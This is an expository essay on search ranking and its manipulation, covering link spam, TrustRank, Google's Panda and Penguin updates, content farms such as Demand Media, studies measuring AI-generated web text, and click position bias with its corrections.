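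Suppose a site has a home page and one other page, which link to each other. If the owner adds a link from the home page to a useful outside site, and no PageRank flows back, the home page loses 57% of its PageRank. On a site with twenty inner pages that all link back to the home page, the loss is about 11%. An owner who understood the formula could raise the home page's score by not linking to other sites.

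Nofollow removed honest links from the data in another way. Software that labelled every link in a comment excluded a reader's recommendation of a good repair manual along with the spam. English Wikipedia has labelled all its links to outside sites since 2007, although its editors often choose them with care and PageRank was meant to collect that kind of judgement.

Links can become a much worse signal of quality when honest publishers link less, even if spam doesn't increase. Suppose that quality and spam at first contribute equally to the variance in link counts, so that half the variance reflects quality. If honest publishers then place half as many links at every level of quality, and spam stays the same, only a fifth of the variance reflects quality.

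A crawl cannot record links that nobody made. Google's later policy change suggests that it thought the links labelled nofollow were useful. In 2019 it began to treat nofollow as a hint that it could ignore, explaining that links contain useful information. It also introduced a separate "sponsored" label for paid links, which lets publishers disclose a payment without implying that every unendorsed link is an advertisement.

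### TrustRank

Brin and Page's suggestion of favouring chosen pages became a practical method six years later in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004). The method starts from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good pages. If a person vouches for a few pages, the pages those link to are probably good too. Confidence should fall with each further link, and should be lower when the linking page has hundreds of links, since its owner probably took less care over each one.

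"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" demonstrates its method on an imaginary web of seven pages, four good and three spam. A program first runs PageRank with all the links reversed to find pages from which many others can be reached. It selects pages 2, 4 and 5. A human expert inspects them and finds that 2 and 4 are good and 5 is spam, so 2 and 4 become the seeds.

The program then runs PageRank in the normal direction, except that the bored surfer jumps only to the two seeds, with equal probability. These are the scores after twenty rounds with c = 0.85.

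| Page | Type | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, but no page links to it | 0 |
| 2 | good, seed | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 0.12 |
| 4 | good, seed, but links to page 5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | spam | 0.13 |
| 6 | spam | 0.05 |
| 7 | spam | 0.05 |

Two of the scores are clearly wrong. Page 1 scores zero because no page links to it, and a good new site would score zero for the same reason. Page 5 scores higher than page 3 because the owner of page 4 linked to page 5, perhaps by mistake. The expert had already identified page 5 as spam, but the method uses only the pages the expert judged good.

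Spammers can trick honest people into linking to pages that promote spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of computer manuals, but also contain hidden links to spam. When people link to the manuals, they help the spam rank higher.

For the real web, Gyöngyi and colleagues used the same AltaVista index of 31 million sites. Choosing seeds was harder than in the example because many of the sites with the best reversed scores were spam. Spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large list of websites edited by volunteers, which gave them pages that linked to much of the web. The researchers therefore removed every candidate that did not appear in a major web directory, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178. They accepted only sites run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company, because these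 were less likely to deteriorate.

To test the result, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups in order of PageRank, with each group holding 5% of the total score. The top group contained only 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000, of which 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest group and half of those in the ninth and tenth groups, although PageRank once had a reputation for resisting spam because small changes to links have little effect on scores across the whole web.

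When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and divided them into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were. Lower down, TrustRank was much less useful. In its top ten groups together, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate good from bad among them.

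Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, that one of them did all the classifying. He had watched professional spam-hunters at work, but he had also helped invent the method. A more basic limitation is that the test measured TrustRank on a web that had adapted to other rankers. In the notation of performative prediction, the data came from D(θ) for the old θ. Once a search engine used TrustRank, a spammer would have less reason to build boosting pages and more reason to seek links from sites near the seeds.

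### Which measures can resist invented pages?

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) proves that a ranking must use some trusted pages to have any resistance to a spammer who can create unlimited pages for free and link them in any way. In the paper's model, the spammer can also take over existing pages by spending money or effort, except for a few trusted ones.

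To prove this, suppose a spammer copies every page and link on the web and never connects the copy to the original. One of the two halves must receive at least half of the total score. The pattern of links is the same in both halves, so it can't be used to tell which is the copy, and the spammer's half may get the higher score without any links from the original.

Suppose instead that the bored surfer always returns to one trusted page. Then the surfer can reach a made-up page only through a chain of links from the trusted page, so the spammer has to take over a page that already has some score. But this ranking gives too much score to the trusted page and its neighbours. With c = 0.85, the trusted page alone gets at least 15% of all the score on the web.

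To correct this, Farach-Colton and colleagues calculate a separate ranking from each of several trusted pages, keep the lowest score that each page receives, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A page then gains little from being near one trusted site, because the ranking uses its lower score from a more distant one. With m trusted pages, the ranking keeps at least about 1/(3m) of the resistance that a single trusted page provides. It also stays close to the ranking of a surfer who never jumps, as long as jumps are rare and the position of a surfer who follows links soon stops depending on the starting page. The real web may not meet those conditions, and it may have no site that is truly beyond a spammer's reach.

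Cheng and Friedman had reached a similar conclusion in 2005 about reputation systems in general, such as those that score traders in an online market. They proved that no symmetric measure can resist "sybils", or invented identities, apart from trivial measures such as giving everybody the same score. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of connections, so that renaming the participants wouldn't change their scores. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric. Traupman concludes from this, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, that a sybil-proof system has to be fully personalised, meaning that it calculates scores from a particular participant's point of view.

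Cheng and Friedman also showed that some personalised measures resist spammers who add pages. One, based on maximum flow, treats links as pipes of limited width and scores a page by how much water could reach it from a trusted page. Suppose the pipes from the rest of the web into a spammer's pages can together carry 3 units. However many pages the spammer adds, and however they are connected, none can receive more than 3 units. A single page could receive as much if all those pipes led straight to it.

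This guarantee still leaves search results open to spam because the measure calculates the flow to each page separately. A thousand made-up pages could each score 3 and fill the results for a query. The guarantee also doesn't help when incoming links are for sale, since a spammer can pay a newspaper for a link and increase the flow without using made-up pages.

### Penguin and the private networks

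By 2012 Google was willing to demote sites for how they had obtained their links. In April it announced a ranking update, later known as Penguin, that would lower the rankings of sites it believed were violating its quality guidelines. One of its two examples was a page stuffed with keywords. The other was a page with unusual linking patterns. Its links had nothing to do with the surrounding text, which a program had reworded until it made no sense.

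Google expected Penguin to change the results of about 3.1% of English queries enough for a regular user to notice. The figure was similar for German, Chinese and Arabic, but 5% for Polish because it had more spam. Panda, an earlier update aimed at low-quality pages, noticeably affected about 12% of queries at its launch. These percentages measure how much the results changed, not how much they improved. Google published the Penguin figures before the launch, so they could not include the effects of publishers' responses. Later Penguin refreshes were slow to arrive, which affected how quickly penalised sites could recover.

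Google did not disclose the signals that Penguin used, but the update's general aim was enough to make obvious link schemes riskier. A private blog network is less obvious. One owner runs a number of seemingly unrelated blogs, often on expired domains that other sites still link to, and uses them to link to the sites the owner wants to promote. The blogs avoid linking to each other, unlike the targets in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's alliances. But they must link to the promoted sites, so an investigator who finds one blog can follow its links to those sites and look for other blogs that link to them. Google manually penalised a number of these networks in September 2014.

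Links are still a ranking signal, and PageRank still feeds Google's measures of quality, though Google may now calculate it differently. An exhibit from the antitrust case describes PageRank as a signal of how far a page is from a known good source. That sounds much closer to TrustRank, and to the variant of PageRank that Brin and Page thought hard to mislead, than to the original model of a surfer who might land on any page.

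## What did content farms do to signals read from pages?

A search engine has to read a page's words to know which queries the page could answer, and the publisher controls those words. Some early rankers scored a page higher if it repeated the words of the query or had them in its title. Publishers responded with keyword stuffing, filling pages with popular search terms unrelated to the rest of the page. A page about sewing machines that also contains "cheap flights" and "free music" can turn up for three kinds of query.

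### The statistics of stuffed pages

Programs could write keyword-stuffed pages with little effort, but the pages looked odd when many were examined together. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed that machine-made spam would be a statistical outlier. Warning signs included long host names with many dashes and digits, and sites whose pages all had nearly the same number of words.

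Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested measures of a page's text. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from a 2004 crawl by MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine, and labelled each one by hand, judging 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam.

Some of the measures were simple. Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not. Words on a typical page averaged five letters, but half the pages whose words averaged eight letters were spam, partly because spammers ran words together ("freepictures") to attract searchers who left out the space.

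Another measure used an ordinary compression program, which shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to the first copy. A typical page shrank to about half its size. Pages with more repetition shrank further, and 70% of those that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam.

The researchers also measured how unusual a page's phrases were. They counted how often each three-word phrase occurred in the whole crawl, took its share of all phrases as its probability P, and gave a page with k phrases the score

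−(1/k) × [log P(phrase 1) + … + log P(phrase k)]

Rare phrases raise a page's score. Spam was common among pages with very low and very high scores, probably because some spam repeated stock phrases and some strung together random dictionary words, producing phrases that hardly anybody writes.

The best single measure, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12% of all pages, so Ntoulas and colleagues combined the measures in decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that a program learns from labelled examples. They trained ten trees in turn, each with more weight on the pages that earlier trees had got wrong, and combined the results. This caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good pages, or 1.3%.

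As in the TrustRank test, the spammers had not yet had a chance to respond to the new method. Ntoulas and colleagues expected them to adapt, and pointed out that adding common words to nonsense would defeat one of the method's measures. They argued that a filter doesn't have to be perfect as long as it makes effective spam more expensive than genuine content, but they did not consider what would happen if genuine content became very cheap.

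### How a content farm worked

A content farm is a company that publishes huge numbers of articles on whatever people search for, as cheaply as it can while keeping them readable. The best documented is Demand Media, which was founded in 2006 and ran the how-to site eHow. It went public in January 2011 and had to describe its business to investors.

Demand Media chose article topics based on what people searched for. It recorded the searches that brought people to its own sites and licensed more search data from other companies, according to the share filing quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* (2010). It used algorithms to find topics that people wanted and advertisers would pay to appear beside. The company wrote in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011, that it aimed to create content with a predicted return above a set minimum. Freelancers checked the proposed titles,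 and writers claimed them from an online list. Editors then checked each article's language and facts, and a program checked it for plagiarism.

By 2010 Demand Media had over 10,000 freelancers and produced more than 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to the filing excerpts in TheDomains' *Demand Media files for its IPO today* (2010). Nieman Lab reported that it often paid about $15 per piece. CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reported that 1,000 page views on the company's own sites brought in an average of $11.81. At that rate, an article earned back a $15 fee after about 1,270 views, though the company also had to cover editing and other costs. Demand Media calculated a 58% rate of return on one batch of articles from 2008. If that rate is annual, it is equivalent to spending $15 and getting $23.70 back a year later.

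Demand Media was learning from Google's rankings. It estimated the return on new articles from the advertising income of old ones, and that income depended heavily on where Google had ranked them. If Google ranked eHow's articles on stain removal highly, stain removal would look like a good subject for more articles. Demand Media warned investors that a change in search engines' methods could impair its predictions.

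Demand Media also depended on Google for much of its income. In 2011 Google searches led to about 54% of eHow's page views, and Google's advertising and content deals supplied 33% of the company's revenue, up from 18% in 2009. Google took a share of the advertising money, so it stood to lose some income if it demoted eHow.

### Relevant pages that were not worth reading

An eHow article would pass most tests for keyword stuffing, because a person had written it in ordinary sentences about one subject. Its title often matched a query closely, because the article had been written to answer that query. Danny Sullivan's Search Engine Land article describes three eHow pages about applying for a credit card online, two with exactly the same title. Their wording differed, but he saw no reason for a reader to want more than one.

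Content farm pages were relevant by the signals then in use, which measured whether a page was about the right subject and in readable English. Those traits had once been a fair guide to whether a page was any good. Someone who wrote a whole article about treadle-machine belts in 2000 probably knew something about them, since there was little other reason to write it. Once a company would commission the article just because people searched for the topic, a matching title and clean prose were much weaker evidence that the writer knew the subject.

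Suppose 100 pages match a query exactly and 60 of them are good. If content farms add 200 matching pages, of which 40 are good, the share of good pages falls from 60% to about 33%. A ranker that relies on exact matches now does worse, even though the number of good pages has risen from 60 to 100.

Content farms were harder to condemn than keyword stuffers. Sullivan thought many of Demand Media's articles were helpful. Amit Singhal, the engineer in charge of Google's ranking, had told the *Financial Times* that filling a gap in the available information was good for the world.

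### Panda

On 24 February 2011 Google announced an update, later known as Panda, meant to lower the rankings of sites that copied from others or added little of value. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the update noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States.

Google's engineers used outside raters' judgments of quality to build a classifier to separate low-quality sites from sites like Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Singhal and Matt Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team, told *Wired* in March 2011 that the raters had answered questions about pages, such as whether they would give the site their credit card details.

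In May, Google published 23 questions of this kind in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011). One is whether readers would expect to see the article in a printed magazine. Others, such as whether a site chooses its topics by guessing what might rank well, describe content farms almost exactly. Google kept the signals themselves secret. A program can't directly measure whether a reader would trust an article, so the classifier had to use measurable properties that tend to go with trust. Publishers could try to imitate those properties too.

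Panda made weak articles more expensive for content farms. Google warned that poor content on one part of a site could lower the whole site's rankings, and advised publishers to improve, merge or remove it, or move it to another domain. Before Panda, Demand Media could lose at most roughly what it had spent on a bad article. After Panda, the article could also reduce traffic to the rest of eHow, the company's site with over 3 million articles. If each article earned $10 a year, a batch of bad ones that cut the site's traffic by 1% would cost $300,000 a year.

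Google compared the sites Panda affected with the sites users chose to block. A week before announcing Panda, it had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use data from the extension, but it affected 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. Google called this "strong independent confirmation" of the benefit to users. The overlap is good evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, but it can't show how many good sites Panda demoted, because sites people liked would not be on the list.

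In April Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use the blocking data as a signal when it was confident of the result. Singhal said the new signals affected about 2% of US queries. The change gave Google more information but made users' blocks a weaker independent check on Panda, since the two would now agree partly by design. It also gave publishers a new reason to block their rivals. According to Search Engine Land's *Panda 2.0*, Google limited that risk by using blocks only to confirm other evidence.

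Google extended Panda to most other languages in August but was still testing it in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (Singhal, 2011) reported that Panda typically changed the results of 6–9% of queries in the new languages enough for a user to notice. The effect may have been smaller than in English because content farms had written mainly for English speakers, but Google gave no reason.

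Many owners of demoted sites complained that Google had misjudged them. Google opened a forum thread for them but made no manual exceptions, and Singhal said tests had shown that the algorithm was "very accurate". Google's announcements gave no error rate. Ntoulas and colleagues had labelled every page in their sample, so they could report how many good pages they had wrongly flagged. Without similar labels for Panda, outsiders could not tell how many complaints were justified.

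### Demand Media after Panda

In April 2011, Demand Media said that outside estimates had "significantly overstated" eHow's traffic loss, and it kept its financial forecast unchanged, according to TheDomains' *Demand Media issues statement on Google's Panda* (2011). By November, search referrals had fallen 20% and eHow's page views 12%, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media* (2011). The company's shares had lost nearly 69% since it went public in January.

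In its annual report, Demand Media acknowledged a "substantial reduction" in referrals from Google. It dated eHow's decline to the second quarter, which suggests that the April extension hurt the site more than the original launch. The company began to change how it produced articles and put more money into video, including a sponsorship deal with YouTube, which Google owns.

Demand Media survived Panda. Its total revenue, which included revenue from a large domain name registration business, grew by 28% in 2011. Its shares rose more than 30% in one day in February 2012, when investors saw signs that the company was recovering (Fowler, 2012, *Demand Media stock soars as 4Q results renew hope*).

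### When writing became almost free

Demand Media had to pay a person for every article, and language models have removed most of that cost. To test a detector in *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) had language models write new text for roughly 17,600 web pages on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page. At Demand Media's 2010 advertising rates, two page views would cover the cost of writing one of these pages, compared with about 1,270 for a $15 article.

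Google introduced its helpful content system in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Like Panda, it could lower the rankings of a whole site, in this case if much of the site's content seemed made for search engines rather than for people. In March 2024 Google merged this system into its main ranking systems and announced its policy on scaled content abuse. An earlier policy had dealt with program-generated spam, but under the new one Google no longer had to show whether a person or a program had written the pages.

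Google expected the March 2024 changes and its earlier work together to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it raised the figure to 45%. It did not publish a method for outsiders to check either number. Both figures measure only what searchers saw, so the number of such pages on the web could have grown greatly even if the figures are accurate.

### How much of the web do machines write?

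Researchers outside Google have tried to measure how much text on the web comes from language models. This differs from measuring spam, since a shop owner may use a language model to tidy up a good guide.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites monthly from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, a commercial detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers found no significant evidence that factual accuracy fell as the share of AI text rose. The compression ratio, the best single sign of spam in 2006, had almost no correlation with that share (−0.02). Monthly averages are a coarse test, but the result is plausible because a language model can write a fluent page without repeating itself.

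Detectors make mistakes, and these can bias the total in either direction. Suppose a detector catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones. If the true share of AI pages is p, the detector flags sp + f(1 − p) of all pages. Rearranging gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector with s = 72% and f = 4.5% flags 20% of pages, the implied true share is about 23%. If it flags 4.5%, the implied true share is zero.

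Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made a more elaborate correction of this kind for 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated false alarms from pages crawled before 2022, when there was very little AI text. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human text in their test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in one collection, but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

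After correction, an estimated 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. That is much lower than the 32.8% Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later. The 10% is not corrected for the detector's errors. The detector had flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if it caught 72% of AI pages, the formula would raise the 10% to about 13%.

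Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up about 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the 32.8% figure only to about 19%. The remaining gap may come from the two teams' different detector thresholds or from how they extracted the text. The upward trend is therefore more certain than the exact share.

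Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, which is close to the result from the Internet Archive. But the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes in its description of the methods that only 10–15% of pages carry a date. Those pages may not be typical.

AI text is less common on sites with many links from important sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank and estimated an AI share of 11.6% for pages on the top 900 or so domains and 27.5% for pages on the bottom 90%. A ranker that favours well-linked sites will therefore tend to show searchers a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole contains, even without detecting it.

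In 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 queries taken from the titles of articles on wikiHow, a how-to site that covers much the same ground as eHow. Like Panda, they classified whole sites in the results rather than single pages. In their tests, they missed about 15% of machine-written sites when they used one page per site and about 2% when they used 15, because a detector's mistakes on individual pages tend to average out. They wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites, including one that hosts the Bible, whose text language models learn well in training.

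Of the classifiable sites in Bing's results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. About two-thirds of the queries had at least one such site in the top 20 results. Among sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, the share was 20.9%, up from 2% in late 2022. The 13.6% and 20.9% figures are probably too low, because the detector misses text from the newest models. The difference between them doesn't show how much Bing filtered out, since the search results are from a year earlier.

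The machine-written sites seem to have a business model much like a content farm's. He and Govindan found that many of them share an owner. They are less likely than other sites to encourage visitors to return, for example by offering a subscription, and they appear to make their money from one-time visitors.

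## Can clicks mislead a ranker without any spammer?

Clicks can mislead a ranker even without the profit motive behind link farms and content farms. A page gets some of its clicks because of its content and some because of where the ranker placed it. Researchers call the effect of placement "position bias".

### What people look at and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google. Each student looked up the answers to ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, using any queries they liked. The researchers got usable eye recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

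In the second phase, some students saw Google's results in their original order, while a program swapped the top two results for others and reversed the whole page for the rest. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

In the first phase, students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often. Perhaps the first result was usually better, or perhaps students trusted Google to put the best result first. To find out, the researchers asked other people to judge which results looked more promising. They then counted the searches in the second phase where a student clicked on only one of the top two results.

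| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | first | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | first | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | second | 10 | 7 |

The better result got 34 of 36 clicks when it came first, but only 9 of 24 when it came second. The numbers are small, and the same few students made many of the clicks, so the standard significance test the researchers used probably overstates the certainty. But the gap is wide and appears in both groups.

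The students noticed quality. When the results were reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and students clicked less often. But they settled for worse results. A click seems to mean that a result looked better than the others the person saw, which is weaker evidence than a judgement that the page is good.

Joachims and colleagues therefore suggested learning from comparisons between results. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third is probably better. Such comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time in the first phase, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The method remained accurate even when the results were shown in reverse order. It works because position bias can't explain why a user would skip a higher result and click on a lower one.

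Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, later measured the effect of position in people's everyday searches. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results alone or made one of several changes. Over five months it collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

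Google's top result had a click rate of 43% in its usual place, 24% when the extension moved it to second, and about 16% in third. Because the extension chose the order at random, the difference must come from position, not page quality. The researchers personally recruited the participants, who may not be typical, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK when a result dropped two places.

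Position seems to matter less for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study in which moving a search ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21%. In the browser experiment, the top ordinary result got about 79% more clicks in first place than in second.

In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. They concluded that all these orders were "close to performatively stable", so a search engine that learned only from clicks would tend to keep whichever order it started with. Google's order still had some merit, because its usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

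### A wrong ranking that confirms itself

Suppose two pages answer the same query. Page A is in first place, where 60% of users see it, and it is useful to 40% of those who look. Page B is in second place, where 30% see it, and it is useful to 50% of those who look. If people click on a page whenever they see it and it is useful to them, 1,000 searches produce these clicks:

A: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 240

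B: 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150

A naive learner that ranks pages by their clicks will keep A on top. Every further 1,000 searches will give A 240 clicks and B 150, as the learner predicts, so there is no error to correct. The ranking is performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same ranking.

It is also the wrong ranking. With B on top, B would get 300 clicks and A 120, so 420 of every 1,000 searches would lead to a useful click instead of 390 (ignoring people who click on both). The naive learner would also have kept that order if it had started with it. The starting order determines the outcome unless one page is more than twice as useful as the other.

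More data does not help, since a million searches would produce 240,000 clicks for A and 150,000 for B. Hardt's result that retraining can recover the right order does not apply, because it assumes that feedback adds to quality in proportion to the model's prediction. Here a page's position multiplies its clicks, and the multiplier jumps when two pages swap places.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

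If the search company knows how many people see each position, it can correct the count. Dividing A's 240 clicks by 0.6 gives 400, and dividing B's 150 by 0.3 gives 500, which puts B on top. This method is called inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the chance that a user looks at a given position. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, give the model behind it:

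P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(page is relevant)

Dividing by the first factor leaves the relevance. In training, the company gives more weight to clicks in positions that fewer people see, so a click on B would count twice as much as a click on A.

The company first has to estimate the propensities, which are the chances that a person looks at each position. One way is to compare a page's click rates in the different positions where it appeared for the same query. The method also assumes that the chance of looking depends only on position, although a person who finds the answer at the top may never look at the second result.

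Trust causes a further problem, because the model assumes that people judge a result the same way wherever they see it. The Cornell students looked at the top two results almost equally, so dividing by each result's chance of being seen would hardly have changed the gap in clicks. A company can include the effect of trust by estimating propensities from click rates instead of eye movements, but trust may not reduce every page's clicks in the same proportion.

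The correction can also magnify chance events. If only 1% of users look at a position, one accidental click there counts as much as 60 clicks on A. Hager and colleagues limited this by capping the weight of any click at ten times that of a click in first place. Weighting clicks can't help a page that never appeared in the results, because it has no clicks to multiply.

Most tests of these methods have used simulated clicks, often generated from the same model that the correction assumes. Researchers made a harder test possible by releasing logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 other queries. In the original tests on these logs, four correction methods did no better overall than ignoring position bias.

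Those tests had serious flaws. Hager and colleagues found that a random ordering of the results scored higher than any of the trained models. They also found that the original team had used propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. Hager's team cleaned part of the data, estimated the propensities themselves and ran the comparison again.

Position bias was clearly present. Correcting for it consistently helped models predict clicks, but improved the rankings, as judged by experts, only slightly or not at all. The researchers also trained six language models from scratch. The best one used no correction and scored 8.48 on a measure that rewards putting relevant pages near the top. The same kind of model corrected with inverse propensity scoring got 7.45. BM25, an older formula that scores pages by matching their words to the query, did better than every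 model the researchers trained on clicks.

One possible explanation is that the models learned from pages in Baidu's top ten, while the experts had also rated pages from much further down, which users had probably never seen. Another is that experts may value different things from users. The results come from a single search engine, but they show that removing position bias from clicks does not make them match expert judgements.

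### Do search engines make popular pages more popular?

Position bias could also affect links, because people often link to pages they find through a search engine. If the engine ranks pages by their links, a popular page gets more visitors, and some of them link to it, which makes it harder to overtake.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for this pattern by downloading 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and comparing the links to the 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. This doesn't show that search engines were responsible, since people who only follow links also find popular pages more easily.

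The researchers used a model to estimate the search engines' share of the effect. In the model, a page's popularity, P, is the fraction of users who like it. Visits are proportional to P if people find pages only by following links, and to P^(9/4) if everybody uses one search engine that ranks pages by popularity. The exponent is 9/4 because, in real data, clicks fall with the 3/2 power of a page's rank, and rank falls with the 3/2 power of its popularity.

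A page with a popularity of 0.9 therefore gets 9 times as many visits as one with 0.1 if people follow links, but 140 times as many if they search. Search puts new pages at the greatest disadvantage. In the link-following model, an obscure page's popularity grows by about the same percentage each month, however obscure it is. In the search model, a page with a hundredth of another page's popularity grows about 300 times more slowly in percentage terms.

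In Cho and Roy's example, everyone who visits a page likes it, but only one user in 100 million knows about it at first. The page takes 66 times as long to become popular through search as through links. For most of that time almost nobody visits it, and then its popularity jumps nearly all at once.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, came to the opposite conclusion after measuring traffic. For 28,164 sites, they estimated the number of links to each site with Yahoo and its visits with Alexa's browser toolbar. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links would get ten times as much traffic. The search model predicts about 60 to 180 times as much. In the part of the data that fits a simple power law, such a site got about six times as much.

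Their explanation is that people search for specific things. A national newspaper has far more links than the Leeds sewing-machine shop, but it doesn't compete with the shop for "reconditioned sewing machine" if it has no page on the subject. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, describes how they tested this. They found out how many pages matched each of 200,000 real queries, then simulated 4.5 million searches with a similar mix of broad and narrow queries. The simulated traffic closely matched the real traffic.

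The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cho and Roy suggest treating their model as a contest between pages for one query, such as "XML". Fortunato and colleagues compared sites across all queries at one point in time, so their data can't show how long a new page waits to be noticed. Search engines could help people find a page on a rare sewing machine and still keep a good new guide to XML hidden for years.

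Neither study isolated the effect of search engines on real traffic. The 66-fold delay assumes that people find pages only through search engines, and the Alexa figures include visits that didn't come from search. A later study, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), separated traffic by source and found that search engines favoured popular sites less than email or social media did. It also found that web traffic as a whole had become more biased towards popular sites since 2006.

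### Showing untested pages on purpose

A search engine can find out whether a low-ranked page is good by sometimes showing it higher. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed doing this at random. In one version of their method, the top result stays fixed, because someone searching for a university expects to see its home page there. For each place below it, the engine has a 10% chance of choosing a random page that no monitored user has visited. Otherwise it uses the next page in the normal order.

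The drawback of swapping results is that searchers see more bad pages. Suppose page B in the two-page example were useful to only 20% of those who looked. With A on top, the two pages would get a total of 300 clicks per 1,000 searches, and with B on top they would get 240. Swapping them in a tenth of searches would reduce clicks by 6 per 1,000 searches, or 2%.

In the original example, where B is better, the swaps would slightly increase useful clicks and also reveal the mistake. After 10,000 searches, B would have been on top 1,000 times with a click rate of about 30%, compared with 24% for A. That gap is too large to be luck. But if people typed the query only 50 times a year, collecting the same evidence would take 200 years, so randomising works best for common queries.

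Pandey and colleagues tried a simple version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. For a randomly chosen half, the site placed new jokes just below 20th place instead of at the bottom. Over 45 days, the share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60% higher in this group. The result is encouraging, but nobody on the site was trying to get a bad joke promoted.

The researchers based the recommended rate of 10% on simulations because, they argued, trying any ranking method on the real web would leave lasting changes in links and visits. The simulations replaced every page that disappeared with a new one of equal quality. A spammer could easily break that assumption. The Leeds rival's 200 town pages would have 200 chances of promotion, compared with one for an honest shop that adds a single page. The search engine would need to filter out spam before choosing pages at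 random.

### Navboost and fake clicks

Evidence from Google's antitrust trial showed how much the company relies on clicks. Navboost, its table of the results people clicked for each query, uses 13 months of data, down from 18 months before 2017. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google collects in 13 months. An internal Google document described Navboost as historically one of the most powerful parts of its ranking system.

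Navboost works by memorising, so it helps little when a query or page is new. Google built later systems, such as RankBrain, partly to fill these gaps by generalising from queries that do have clicks. These systems need far fewer examples than older ones, about a billion compared with up to a trillion. But they also learn from user data, so they could pick up position bias unless Google corrected for it.

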